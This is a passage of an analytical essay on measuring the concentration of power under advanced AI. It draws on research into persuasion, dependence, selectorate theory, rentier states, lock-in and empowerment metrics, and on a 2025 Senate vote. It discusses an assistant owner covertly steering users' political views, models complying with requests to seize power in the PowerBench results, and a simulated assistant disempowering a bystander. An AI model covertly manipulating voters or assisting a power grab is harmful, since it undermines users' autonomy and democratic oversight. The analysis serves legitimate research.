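The experiments make it possible to estimate roughly what an owner could achieve:

average lasting shift = reach × immediate shift × persistence

Suppose an assistant has 100 million users who can vote in a referendum, and its owner secretly steers conversations about it ten months before the vote. Reach is the share of users who have a conversation long enough to resemble those in the experiments. The reach values below are guesses. The other two rows use Hackenburg and colleagues' results, and the range for persistence is based on the margin of error around the 1.9 points that remained.

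| Factor | Low | Middle | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.5% | 5% | 50% | 100 |
| Immediate shift, in points | 9.4 | 12.9 | 15.9 | 1.7 |
| Persistence after about ten months | 3% | 15% | 26% | 8 |

With the middle values, 5 million people move by 1.9 points each, or about 0.1 points averaged over all users. Opinion points are not votes, but if each point of average movement corresponds to one person in a hundred changing sides, the owner gains about 95,000 people. This estimate ranges from about 70,000 to 117,000 if only the immediate shift varies, from 20,000 to 165,000 if only persistence varies, and from 9,500 to 950,000 if only reach varies.

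Reach is therefore the least known of the three factors. The company could find it in its own records, but outsiders would need surveys or donated chats. Persistence matters less than it seems, because the owner can choose when to act. If the same 5 million conversations took place the day before the vote, the estimate would be 645,000. The immediate shift is also less certain than it appears in the table, since people outside a study may pay less attention.

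### Many persuaders or one owner

The estimate assumes that no other assistant pushes in the opposite direction. Experiments provide little evidence about what happens when one does. For example, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) randomly assigned people to chatbots from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI. This design can show whether one company's model is more persuasive than another's, but each person heard only one chatbot arguing one side.

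A simple calculation shows why ownership matters. Suppose five companies have 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent of users, and each independently steers its users for or against a proposal with equal probability. Some of their influence will cancel out. As a fraction of what a single owner of all five could achieve, the typical net push (its root mean square) is:

√(0.40² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.53

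This fraction is the square root of HHI/10,000. With a hundred equal companies, it falls to 0.1. But if all the companies push the same way, as they might on an issue where they share an interest, such as light regulation of AI, the fraction is 1 however many there are. The HHI is therefore a good guide to this kind of power only when the companies' aims are independent.

Counting the campaigns that use AI is also a poor way to estimate the number of independent persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that two rival parties could have equal access to the best model while its supplier decided which positions it would argue for. Power would then move to the supplier. Cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents if suppliers let them use it freely.

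### When persuasion becomes cheap

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models what a ruling elite would do if it could change public opinion at a cost. A share *p* of the public supports policy 1 and the rest support policy 0. The elite can carry out a policy only if at least half the public supports it, and the elite's preference may change from one period to the next. Getting the policy it wants is worth H to the elite, and the cost of moving opinion rises ever more steeply the further opinion is moved.

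In this model, a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split. Suppose 80% of the public supports policy 1 and the elite now wants policy 0. It has to win over 30% of the public, and it stops there because persuading more people would cost more now and make a later reversal more expensive. Once opinion is evenly divided, the elite can get either policy at almost no cost. The cheaper persuasion is, the faster opinion reaches an even split.

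Two rival elites that take turns in power have a reason to do the opposite. An even split would let the next government reverse everything, so the current one may try to build a majority too large for its rival to overturn. If moving opinion by a distance *x* costs kx², the rival will pay for a move of at most:

Δ = √(H/k)

In the simplest version of the model, where each side has one turn, setting H = 1 and k = 100 gives a Δ of 0.1, so a 60% majority is safe. If persuasion becomes cheaper and k falls to 25, a safe majority is 70%. At k = 4 only unanimity is safe, and below that no majority is. In longer versions, which Kunievsky solved by computer, cheap persuasion leads rival elites back towards an even split, because neither can secure a majority that the other can't overturn.

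The model is theoretical and not based on data. In the model, opinion stays wherever the elite puts it, whereas the effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments mostly wore off within a year. The model also assumes that the public never organises against the persuaders and that only the elite in power can persuade. These assumptions probably exaggerate how much control an elite would get for its money.

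Even so, other measures of power would give misleading results in the situation the model describes. Policy always has majority support, so a study that compared policy with public opinion would credit the public with the elite's influence. A country divided almost equally would also look like a healthy, competitive democracy. Kunievsky leaves open whether the elite is public-spirited or self-interested, and the weaker test would help distinguish the two. Opinion under a public-spirited elite should change when the facts do, while a self-interested elite would also shift opinion when only its own interests had changed.

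## Measuring how much the many are needed

In Kunievsky's model, the elite pays for persuasion because it cannot carry out a policy unless half the public supports it. An elite that could govern without the public would have no reason to do so. This suggests also measuring power by how much rulers and owners need other people's work, taxes, military service and obedience. People who are needed can bargain, even if they own little and never win a vote.

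The standard statement of this idea comes from Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*. Emerson, a sociologist, objected to calling anyone simply "powerful", since the same person may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another. He defined power as a property of the relation between two parties:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B's dependence on A grows with how much B wants the things A can provide or withhold, and shrinks as B finds other ways to get them. Emerson gives the example of two children who have only each other to play with. They depend on each other equally, so they take turns. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends only one of them. Emerson predicts that the befriended child, who now has another playmate, will slowly come to dominate the original playmate, perhaps without either of them understanding why.

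AI could have the same effect on employers and workers as the third child. Emerson thought there was no single correct way to turn his theory into a measurement, but one option is to estimate what each side would lose if the relationship ended. Suppose a worker earns $60,000, her next-best job pays $55,000, and her employer would have to pay $70,000 to replace her. The employer would lose $10,000 a year and she would lose $5,000, so she has the advantage. If an AI system then became available that could do her job for $61,000, the employer would lose only $1,000. Her leverage would have fallen by 90%, even though her job and pay hadn't changed. If other employers bought the system too, her next-best job might get worse, which would make her more dependent on her employer.

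Emerson identified four ways to correct an imbalance of power. The weaker party can want less of what the stronger party offers, find alternatives, give the stronger party status that it comes to value, or join with others to deny the stronger party alternatives. Trade unions do the last. A union of every qualified worker in a trade would lose much of its leverage if employers could buy the same work from an AI company.

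### Rulers and their coalitions

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues developed, applies similar reasoning to political leaders. *Policy Failure and Political Survival*, an early paper on the theory, defines the *selectorate* (S) as the people with a say in choosing leaders. The *winning coalition* (W) is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Leaders tend to buy a small coalition's support with private rewards, but have to rely more on policies that benefit everybody when the coalition is large.

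In a simplified example, a country has a million people, all in the selectorate, and a budget of $1 billion. The leader can divide the money among the winning coalition or spend it on public services worth $5,000 to each resident.

| Winning coalition | W/S | Cash per supporter | Value of services to each supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | $1,000,000 | $5,000 |
| 200,000 | 20% | $5,000 | $5,000 |
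| 500,000 | 50% | $2,000 | $5,000 |

Supporters prefer cash when there are fewer than 200,000 of them and services when there are more. The ratio W/S also affects loyalty. If a challenger is equally likely to pick anyone in the selectorate, a supporter who defects has a W/S chance of joining the next coalition. With a coalition of 1,000 and a selectorate of one million, that chance is one in a thousand, so a defector can expect only $1,000 from a new leader who hands out the whole budget. The current leader can therefore pay supporters far less than $1 million each and keep much of the money. If the selectorate had only 2,000 members, a defector could expect $500,000, and the leader would have to pay supporters more.

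The coalition can be smaller than a majority even in a democracy. *Building Blocks of Politics*, a forum post about the theory, quotes the theory's founders as estimating that a first-past-the-post parliamentary system requires the support of about a quarter of the selectorate or less. With two parties, a prime minister needs half the votes in half the seats, which is a quarter of all votes.

W is much harder to observe outside elections. Early studies derived it from general scores for democracy, which made it hard to separate the effect of coalition size from that of democracy. In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) built a measure from the indicators of V-Dem, a research project that rates countries' political institutions. They compared it with eight common indicators of regime type, using 30 measures of what governments provide, and it generally did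 better. A V-Dem policy brief adds that a regime's survival also depends on how diverse its supporters are, which a head count would not measure.

Advanced AI could make indicators based on election rules misleading. Suppose a country has 10 million voters and its government needs half of them to win an election. To ignore an election it had lost, the government might need 50,000 soldiers, police officers and officials to obey it. If AI did nine-tenths of their work, the government would need only 5,000. An indicator based on election rules would put the winning coalition at 5 million with or without AI.

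Selectorate theory also predicts that leaders who mainly fear a mass revolt will try to widen their coalition, which makes the country more democratic, while those who mainly fear a coup will try to shrink it (Smith 2022). AI surveillance that made revolts easy to stop would remove a reason to share power.

### The same votes and incomes, with less leverage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how AI might weaken people's leverage. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot function without people's labour and thought. States that needed educated workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers had reason to provide schools and extend political rights.

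If AI took over this work, elections could continue and the laws could stay the same, but a government would lose less by ignoring voters. Incomes might not fall. Suppose a household earns $60,000, pays $15,000 in tax and keeps $45,000. Its members lose their jobs to AI, and the government replaces their take-home pay with $45,000 raised from taxes on AI companies. The household can buy what it could before, but it now depends on payments from a government that no longer needs its taxes. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such redistribution can give the state economic leverage over its citizens.

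### Indicators of dependence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several ways to track the decline of human influence. Of these, labour's share of national income has the best data. They put it at around 60% in the United States and say it has been remarkably stable for over a century. A narrower series from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which covers only nonfarm businesses, stood at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The International Labour Organization's global estimate was 52.4% in 2024. These series use different definitions, so only changes within each one are evidence of a trend.

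Governments depend on workers even more than the economy does. In the 2025 fiscal year, about half of US federal revenue came from individual income tax, a third from payroll taxes and less than a tenth from corporate income tax. Individual income tax also falls on dividends and capital gains, but if 70% of it falls on pay, labour provides roughly two-thirds of federal revenue (0.7 × 50% + 33%). Across the rich countries of the OECD, personal income taxes and social security contributions raise about half of all tax revenue. If AI replaced many workers, governments would need to raise that money elsewhere. A government that raised it from a handful of AI companies would come to depend on them instead, so the number of large taxpayers is also worth tracking.

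Labour's share could give a late warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before it is complete. The share measures what employers pay, not what they would lose if workers left, so it would miss the change for the worker in the earlier example, who lost most of her leverage while her pay stayed the same. It can also understate leverage for the same reason. Air-traffic controllers earn a tiny fraction of national income but could ground a country's aircraft. And the share counts a chief executive's salary as labour income, so it could hold steady while pay became concentrated among a few people.

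Kulveit and colleagues also want to measure AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, which national accounts do not do. Adding up the revenue of AI companies would leave out the systems that businesses build for themselves, and falling prices would distort the figure. If AI did ten times as much work at a twentieth of the price, spending on it would halve while people's dependence on it grew.

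Another proposal is to track what fraction of major corporate decisions AI makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. No statistical office collects these figures. Companies could report them, but a manager who approves 200 AI recommendations a day and changes none would probably appear in the data as a human decision-maker. An auditor could learn more by planting 100 bad recommendations and counting how many the manager rejects, though this would show only whether people are supervising the AI, not whose interests they have in mind.

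For politics, the suggested indicators include the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether people can understand it. Data are plentiful because governments publish their laws, and software can count the words, cross-references and exceptions in laws going back decades. It is less certain that the measure is valid. Tax codes were hard to understand long before AI could draft them, and AI may help citizens understand complicated laws. The measure would also rate a one-line statute that lets a president rule by decree as very simple, even though it concentrates power.

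The role of AI in the security forces, also on their list, seems closer to what matters. Many governments publish how many soldiers and police officers they employ. CINC, the index of national capability, counts soldiers as part of a state's strength, but they are also people whose cooperation the state needs. If an army replaced half its soldiers with equally effective machines, its country's CINC score would fall while its commander gained power over everyone else. To detect this, an analyst would need to know not only staff numbers but also how many people could stop an operation by refusing to take part, which armed forces are unlikely to publish.

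For culture, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much widely consumed content is made by people and how much by AI, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI have become. Surveys can cover the relationships. Estimates of content depend on software that detects AI-written text, and this software makes mistakes. If a detector catches 80% of AI articles and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, it will flag 12.5% of articles when AI wrote 10%, and 5% when AI wrote none. Much content also combines human and AI work. And even if people wrote everything, one company could still control what everyone read through its ranking system.

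### What oil states can teach

Some governments already have a large income that requires little work from their citizens. Political scientists call these countries rentier states, and most get that income from oil. In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to the "resource curse" that afflicts many of these countries. They argue that states and companies that get their income from AI will lose the incentive to invest in people.

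A good deal of evidence links oil to autocracy. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) analysed 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian, even after allowing for other differences such as income. It also found signs that their governments used low taxes and generous spending to relieve pressure for democracy, and that they spent more on their armed forces.

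Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, studied how governments respond to a threat of revolution. Those whose revenue required little labour from citizens, such as money from natural resources or foreign aid, tended to restrict public goods such as freedom of assembly and to become more authoritarian. Governments without such revenue tended to provide more public goods and to democratise. This fits the dependence theory well, because a government funded by its people's work loses income when it stops them from meeting and communicating.

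Researchers still dispute whether oil causes autocracy. Oil-rich countries may have been authoritarian for other reasons, including their colonial history and their neighbours. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to account for this by following individual countries over long periods, some of them from 1800. They found that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as their income from oil and minerals grew. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the damage began only around the end of the 1970s, after many governments had taken over their oil industries. Before that, foreign companies had kept much of the profit. If they are right, both the size of the profits from AI and whether they reach the government matter.

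Norway is the best-known exception. It had been a democracy for decades when it found large oil deposits in 1969, and it remains one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive large unearned revenue. But Norway puts its oil revenue into a national fund, spends only a small percentage of the fund each year, and still taxes its workers heavily. Its government never stopped needing those taxes, so Norway is an imperfect test of what happens when a government no longer needs to tax its workers.

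Oil states also test only part of the argument about AI. Oil revenue can pay for soldiers and police officers but cannot replace them, so even the richest oil monarchy has to keep its security forces loyal. AI might remove that constraint too, and the oil states would then understate the danger. On the other hand, oil revenue often goes straight to the government, while private companies earn most of the profits from AI. A government would have to tax or seize those profits, and the companies could resist.

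### Institutions and new kinds of work

Rights have often outlasted the bargains that produced them, as people who are less worried about AI can point out. Rich democracies did not take the vote away from people when they retired, and countries that abolished conscription did not take it away from young men. But both groups lived among millions of other people whose work the state still needed.

Emerson's account of authority helps explain what sustains institutions. A university dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty would support the dean. If the dean ordered the lecturer to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the lecturer, so the dean's authority extends only as far as other people would support it. Similarly, a constitution constrains a president only while the government depends on people who would refuse unlawful orders. Legislators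 could preserve some of that dependence by requiring that humans carry out certain tasks, such as authorising arrests. An analyst could count these requirements and check how easily the government could repeal them.

The other reply is that automation has always led to new kinds of work. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this has been true so far, but argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones, which AI may also be able to do. People might still prefer a human nurse, priest or musician, which would support wages and labour's share of income but might do little for workers' political leverage. A strike by the engineers who run the power grid could bring down a government, while a strike by musicians would disappoint their audiences. To judge how far new work preserves leverage, an analyst would need to know who would suffer if it stopped, and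 how soon.

### Whether AI would refuse

If AI does the work of officials and soldiers, perhaps it could also refuse to take part in a seizure of power. *PowerBench* is an early attempt to measure such refusals. It gave 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, 576 requests for help with shifting power. It also included 192 control requests, such as writing dark fiction, that a cautious assistant might decline even though they shifted nobody's power. Another AI model judged whether each response was a refusal, and it agreed with the majority of human judges on 88% of a sample of 60.

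| Request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| Make someone else lose power | 14.5% |
| Take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Control | 20.3% |

The models refused 13.8% of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3% of requests to take it from a whole society. The control requests showed no such trend, which suggests that the models respond to the size of a power grab and are not simply cautious. But models that refused more of the control requests also tended to refuse more of the others, so general caution explains much of the difference between models. Models were also more likely to refuse users who identified themselves as AI agents, and slightly less likely to refuse a foreigner who wanted to take power from an American than the reverse.

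A refusal rate of 41% is a weaker check when it comes from an AI model than from human officials, because copies of the model tend to refuse or comply together. Suppose a plan needs 100 officials and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them cooperate is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. If 100 copies of one AI model do the work instead, and there is a 10% chance that they all refuse and a 90% chance that they all comply, the chance of full cooperation is 90%. Real officials also influence one another, so their refusals are not independent either, but identical copies are an extreme case of this dependence.

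The average across models also matters less than it seems because someone who wants help needs only one willing model, and the most compliant model in *PowerBench* refused only about 1% of all requests. A developer could also retrain its model to refuse less, as could anyone with an open-weight model. The benchmark measures how released models respond to ordinary users, so it is better evidence about those users than about a company's chief executive or a head of state.

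The tests may also overstate or understate how often models refuse in practice. Each consisted of a single message that specified no method, so the tests did not cover persistent users or requests for illegal acts. The models also ran with reasoning switched off, and in a preliminary check on eight models, reasoning lowered refusal on average. A test closer to the disobedient soldier's situation would give AI agents real tools and a series of orders that gradually become unlawful.

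### Whether the change could be undone

Losing leverage is more serious if people cannot get it back. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, defines *lock-in* as civilisation entering, or being drawn towards, a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They think AI could make this possible by enforcing a set of rules indefinitely, since AI systems can copy themselves, store backups and check later versions against the original. A distribution of power could also become permanent in stages. They imagine a dictator who secures power for only ten years, uses them to find ways of keeping it for another twenty, and by then has AI that can entrench the regime permanently.

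They do not propose a way to measure reversibility, and the obvious approach doesn't work. If an arrangement has a constant chance *r* of ending each year, the chance that it survives for *n* years is:

(1 − r)ⁿ

Half of such arrangements would end within 14 years if *r* = 5%, but this would take almost 700 years if *r* = 0.1%. Ten years without a reversal would be unsurprising under either figure, and would not even rule out an *r* of 25%. In MacAskill and Assadi's dictator scenario, the chance of removing the regime also falls over time, so it might be too late to act by the time observers had enough data to estimate it.

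A measure of reversibility also has to specify who could reverse the arrangement. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* points out that "lock-in" suggests a state nobody can escape, whereas the people in power may be able to change things and keep choosing not to. For example, a company's board might be able to withdraw an AI system in an afternoon while the public has no way to make it do so.

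Examining what a reversal would require is more practical. Suppose a tax office replaces 5,000 assessors with AI and keeps the right to cancel the contract at a month's notice. After five years, only 300 people can still do the job by hand, and training replacements would take three years. The office can still cancel the contract, but doing so would leave the government without most of its revenue for years. An analyst could track the number of trained staff, the time needed to switch suppliers and the share of the work the office can do without AI. The office could test these estimates by turning the system off for a day.

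Laws can also make reversal easier. Forethought suggests reauthorisation clauses for major international laws and treaties, so that they would need fresh approval to continue. Such clauses are easy to count, but a renewal vote offers a real choice only if the voters could bear the consequences of refusing. In the tax office's case, legislators would probably renew the contract every time, however much they disliked it.

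## Measuring what people are able to achieve

The household that lives on government payments instead of wages has lost leverage but not income. Anyone who cares mainly about power *to* would say that its power has hardly changed, because on this view a person's power is the range of goals they could reach if they tried. This kind of measure suits evaluating a whole society, which is one of the uses Morriss found for the concept of power.

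Measuring ability also avoids Lukes's problem that the powerful may have shaped what people want. The analyst starts from a long list of goals people might have and works out how many each person could achieve, so a government could not improve the result by persuading its citizens to want less.

### Empowerment

The best-known mathematical version comes from research on artificial agents. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) notes that players of the board game Othello do better on average when they have more moves available, and that money and social status also give people more options. It defines an agent's *empowerment* as the channel capacity between its actions and its later sensor readings, which is the most information its actions could carry into those readings. Empowerment is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of distinguishable results. An agent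 that can reliably produce any of eight results has 3 bits, and one whose actions make no difference has none. Because empowerment measures only what an agent could do (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), it avoids Morriss's exercise fallacy.

However, empowerment includes control that nobody would want. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an agent in darkness that can produce a flash and see it. The flash adds to the agent's empowerment whether or not it is useful. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) constructs a case in which a person has four possible goals and three turns. With one interface, they can flip any one of seven switches each turn, or none, but cannot reach any of the goals. With the other, they can reach whichever goal they choose. Empowerment is higher with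 the useless switches (9 bits) than with the useful interface (3.7 bits).

### Counting the goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, therefore built a metric from goals. For each goal a person might have, V is the chance that they would achieve it, allowing for their mistakes, their limited information and what other people do. Their power is:

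W = log₂(V₁^ζ + V₂^ζ + V₃^ζ + …)

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so that reliable control scores higher than a gamble. With ζ = 2, the metric gives these results:

| Situation | Sum of V² | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice between two certain outcomes | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 |
| Free choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all | 4 × (1/2)² = 1 | 0 |
| One certain outcome, whatever the person does | 1 | 0 |
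| Four equally likely outcomes, whatever the person does | 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4 | −2 |

The second and third rows have the same score, although the person choosing between coin tosses has some influence and the other person has none. So the metric combines influence with predictability. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2 partly because it makes the scale symmetrical, so that complete control over four outcomes scores 2 bits and leaving all four to chance scores −2. Symmetry is a mathematical convenience, and a different ζ would rank some situations differently.

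The metric is more realistic than empowerment because it allows for mistakes. Suppose someone choosing among k options picks the one they want with probability 10/(9 + k). They have 0.7 bits of power with two options and 1.5 bits with nine, which is the maximum. With a hundred options, they would choose correctly only 9% of the time and score −0.2 bits, less than if only one outcome were possible. An AI assistant that generated endless alternatives could reduce its users' power in this way.

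### Adding people together

Heitzig and Potham designed the metric as an objective for AI systems, which would try to increase people's power. They did not want such a system to concentrate power in a few hands, so they needed a total that inequality would reduce. In the notation of their follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), the total is:

P = −log₂(2^(−ξW₁) + 2^(−ξW₂) + …)

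A larger ξ (xi) gives more weight to people with little power. The 2025 formula contains the same sum and ranks distributions of power the same way at any one moment.

With ξ = 1, the value used in the 2025 paper, taking one goal from a person who can reliably reach 100 lowers the total unless someone else with 100 gains at least two, or someone with 200 gains at least five. The total is most sensitive to the loss of a person's last choice. For example, two people with one bit each have a total of 0. If one of them drops to zero bits, the total stays below 0 however much the other gains.

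This protection can fail when enough other people gain power. Three people with one bit each have a total of −0.58. If one loses their last choice and the other two become enormously powerful, the total rises almost to 0. The follow-up proves that the protection holds against gains by up to 2^ξ − 1 other people who start with one bit each. Protecting one person against the gains of a million others therefore requires a ξ of about 20, and protecting them against the gains of the rest of humanity requires about 33. At those values, the total depends almost entirely on the least powerful people. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and they defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

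### What the follow-up changed

The 2026 paper derives most of the metric's form from explicit axioms, so critics can see which assumption they would have to reject. The metric gives less weight to goals that take longer to reach. The paper also assumes that at least one possible goal is already met in every situation, so an individual's score can no longer be negative.

Another axiom is that adding an infinitely powerful person to the population leaves the total unchanged. This makes sense for a metric of disempowerment, but it means that the total would barely change as one actor gained power, until other people lost abilities. The metric therefore helps measure the second part of Stead and Hobbs's definition, the disempowerment of a majority, but is of little use for the first, the acquisition of power.

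Heitzig and Potham also concede that they did not investigate people's ability to influence what other people can achieve, which is much of what political scientists mean by "power over". Their measure can therefore miss most of one person's dependence on another. Suppose a shopkeeper can reach four goals, all by using an AI service that its owner could withdraw at any time. If the chance of withdrawal is 1%, the sum of V² is 4 × 0.99² = 3.92, and the shopkeeper has 1.97 bits instead of 2. The owner could block all four goals, but this lowers the shopkeeper's score by only 0.03 bits. As Morriss's distinction allows, the shopkeeper has plenty of power while still being in the owner's power.

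Simulations suggest that an AI assistant can easily disempower one person by helping another, even when nobody has instructed it to do harm. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), an assistant moved boxes around a five-by-five grid to help a user while a bystander pursued other goals. In 27–56% of layouts, depending on what it was able to do, an assistant trained to maximise the user's empowerment left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant did. An assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander had the same effect in 96% of layouts.

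In a further test, Yang and colleagues trained the assistant to maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts where helping only the user had lowered it, but the user reached fewer goals. People get in each other's way on a grid with few squares, so these percentages are not estimates for real assistants.

### Is power a fixed total?

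*Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?* (Read, 2012) shows that it is a very old assumption that power is a fixed total, so nobody can gain any unless somebody else loses it. The assumption survives in the study of international relations. Robert Gilpin, for instance, held that two states can both grow richer but that one state's gain in power is always another's loss. Thomas Hobbes wrote in one book that power is the excess of one person's power over another's, but in *Leviathan* he defined it as a person's "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good", which two people could increase together.

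Whether one person's loss of power must be another's gain depends partly on the formula used to measure power. In *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, Riker (1964) compared five formal definitions and found that they had very little in common. Under the Shapley–Shubik index, which is based on how often each voter is pivotal, everyone's power adds up to one, so if one voter loses power, others must gain it. Under Dahl's measure, which compares what B does when A acts with what B does when A does not, power can disappear altogether.

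In Riker's example, three people have equal chances of deciding an outcome and no influence over one another. Each has a Shapley–Shubik score of 1/3, but Dahl's M is zero for every pair, in both directions. Riker traced the disagreement to two ideas of causation. Dahl's measure treats a cause as a recipe, something A can do to make B respond, and such a recipe may not exist. The Shapley–Shubik index treats a cause as something closer to a full explanation of the outcome, which always exists.

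Dahl's definition of power does not require the person being influenced to lose anything. Read notes that a good teacher changes what pupils do in ways that benefit them. Researchers made the definition into a theory of winners and losers by looking for power mainly in conflicts. The total amount of control over a single decision is fixed, but people's abilities can grow, and advanced AI could increase them enormously.

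### Progress or concentration

Suppose each of 100 people can reliably reach 16 goals, and AI then lets one of them, the leader, reach about a million (2²⁰). In one scenario, AI also doubles the number everyone else can reach, to 32. In another, the leader uses AI in ways that halve it, to 8. The HHI in the table counts the number of goals each person can reach as that person's holding, and Heitzig and Potham's total uses ξ = 1.

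| | Goals the leader can reach | Goals each other person can reach | HHI | Total, P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 16 | 16 | 100 | −2.6 |
| Everyone gains | about 1 million | 32 | 9,940 | −1.6 |
| Only the leader gains | about 1 million | 8 | 9,985 | −3.6 |

The HHI is nearly the same in both versions and indicates that power has become almost completely concentrated. Heitzig and Potham's total rises in the first version and falls in the second. If AI mostly helped people treat illnesses, learn languages and repair their homes, the total would be the better measure, because one person's success at these things does not prevent another's.

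The HHI is a better guide when people compete. Suppose the chance of winning a lawsuit equals a party's share of the two sides' combined legal ability. A citizen and a company start with 50 units each, so the citizen wins half the time. AI then raises the citizen's ability to 80 and the company's to 800. The citizen now wins only one case in eleven, despite having more legal ability than before. Outcomes in elections, auctions and armed conflicts also depend partly on how each side compares with its rivals.

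In principle, the ability metric can take this into account, since V is the chance of succeeding against whatever opponents do. But the result depends on how the analyst lists the goals. Say the citizen has three other goals, and AI raises the chance of achieving each from 50% to 90%. With "win a lawsuit" as the fourth goal, the citizen's power rises from 0 to 1.3 bits. If the analyst instead lists ten kinds of lawsuit separately, each with the same odds as the single lawsuit goal, the citizen's power falls from 1.7 bits to 1.3. Heitzig and Potham recognise that dividing some goals more finely than others can distort the metric, and that someone could do this to manipulate it. They suggest making every possible state of the world a goal instead, but then the result depends on how finely the model divides the world into states.

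Shares can also give an earlier warning than the total. In the version where everyone gains, the leader might later use the new abilities to take away everyone else's. The HHI would already be high before this happened, whereas the total would fall only once the others started losing options. Heitzig and Potham define a long-term total that includes expected future losses, but it would give a warning only if the model behind it predicted the leader's behaviour.

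### From a grid to a society

Calculating anyone's score requires a model of how they would pursue each goal and of everything that affects whether they succeed. Researchers can build such a model for a very simple world. In the 2025 paper's only experiment, a robot shared a small grid with one simulated person, who was stuck behind a locked door. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The 2026 paper contains no experiments and leaves methods for larger models to later work.

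Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer something closer to a practical instrument, which an AI company could calculate from records of how people use its assistant. It compares p, the rate at which users achieve the goal they are pursuing, with q, the rate at which the same results would satisfy a goal picked at random:

floor = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The floor is a minimum for how much the results reveal about users' goals. If there are 16 possible goals and each result satisfies one of them, q is 1/16. The floor is then 3.1 bits of a possible 4 when the success rate, p, is 90%, and 1.0 bits when it is 50%. An analyst also has to check that p is higher than q, because the results would also reveal something about users' goals if an assistant reliably did the wrong thing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against training a system to raise the figure, since that would corrupt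 the measurement.

Their simulations used random one-step problems with a single person, and they did not apply the floor to real records. That would require labeling what each user wanted, which is difficult when people change their minds mid-conversation. The records would also omit goals people had stopped bringing to the assistant because they had learned it would not help.

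## Whether AI resources turn into political results

The conversion problem is the gap between holding resources and getting results with them. If chips, money and market share are a good guide to political power, the side with more of them should usually win disputes over AI policy. Several cases from American politics in 2025 and 2026 can be used to check this.

### The ban on state AI laws

In 2025, many technology companies wanted Congress to ban states from regulating AI. Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill*, a Bloomberg report, describes the ban as the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta and for investors such as Andreessen Horowitz. Its supporters included two White House technology advisers, the commerce secretary and Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. The House passed a ten-year version as part of President Trump's tax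 and spending bill, but the Senate removed it. An analyst judging by money or by political allies in high office would have expected the ban to become law.

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed moratorium on state AI enforcement. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among its opponents. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) adds labour unions, faith-based organisations and more than 100 consumer and child advocacy groups. This is good evidence against counting only money, but weaker evidence against resource measures in general, because public office is a resource too. An analyst who included public office, however, would have had to decide how to weigh it against the resources of a company such as Microsoft.

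The margin also exaggerates how badly the industry lost. Cruz had agreed on a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. It would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws, including child-protection laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of musicians' voices. Blackburn then backed out and joined Democrats to strike the whole provision. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, report Cruz's view that the compromise could have "passed easily" with her support. Cruz had reason to say this because he sponsored the failed measure, but a leading opponent of the ban also thought, until a few hours before the vote, that it might survive.

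Even Cruz voted to remove the ban. He resembles Dahl's chameleon, the senator who votes with the expected majority, except that Cruz's own preference was well known. Thom Tillis, who opposed the wider bill, cast the only vote to keep the ban. The 99 votes to remove it are therefore weak evidence of how many senators would have accepted a five-year ban the evening before.

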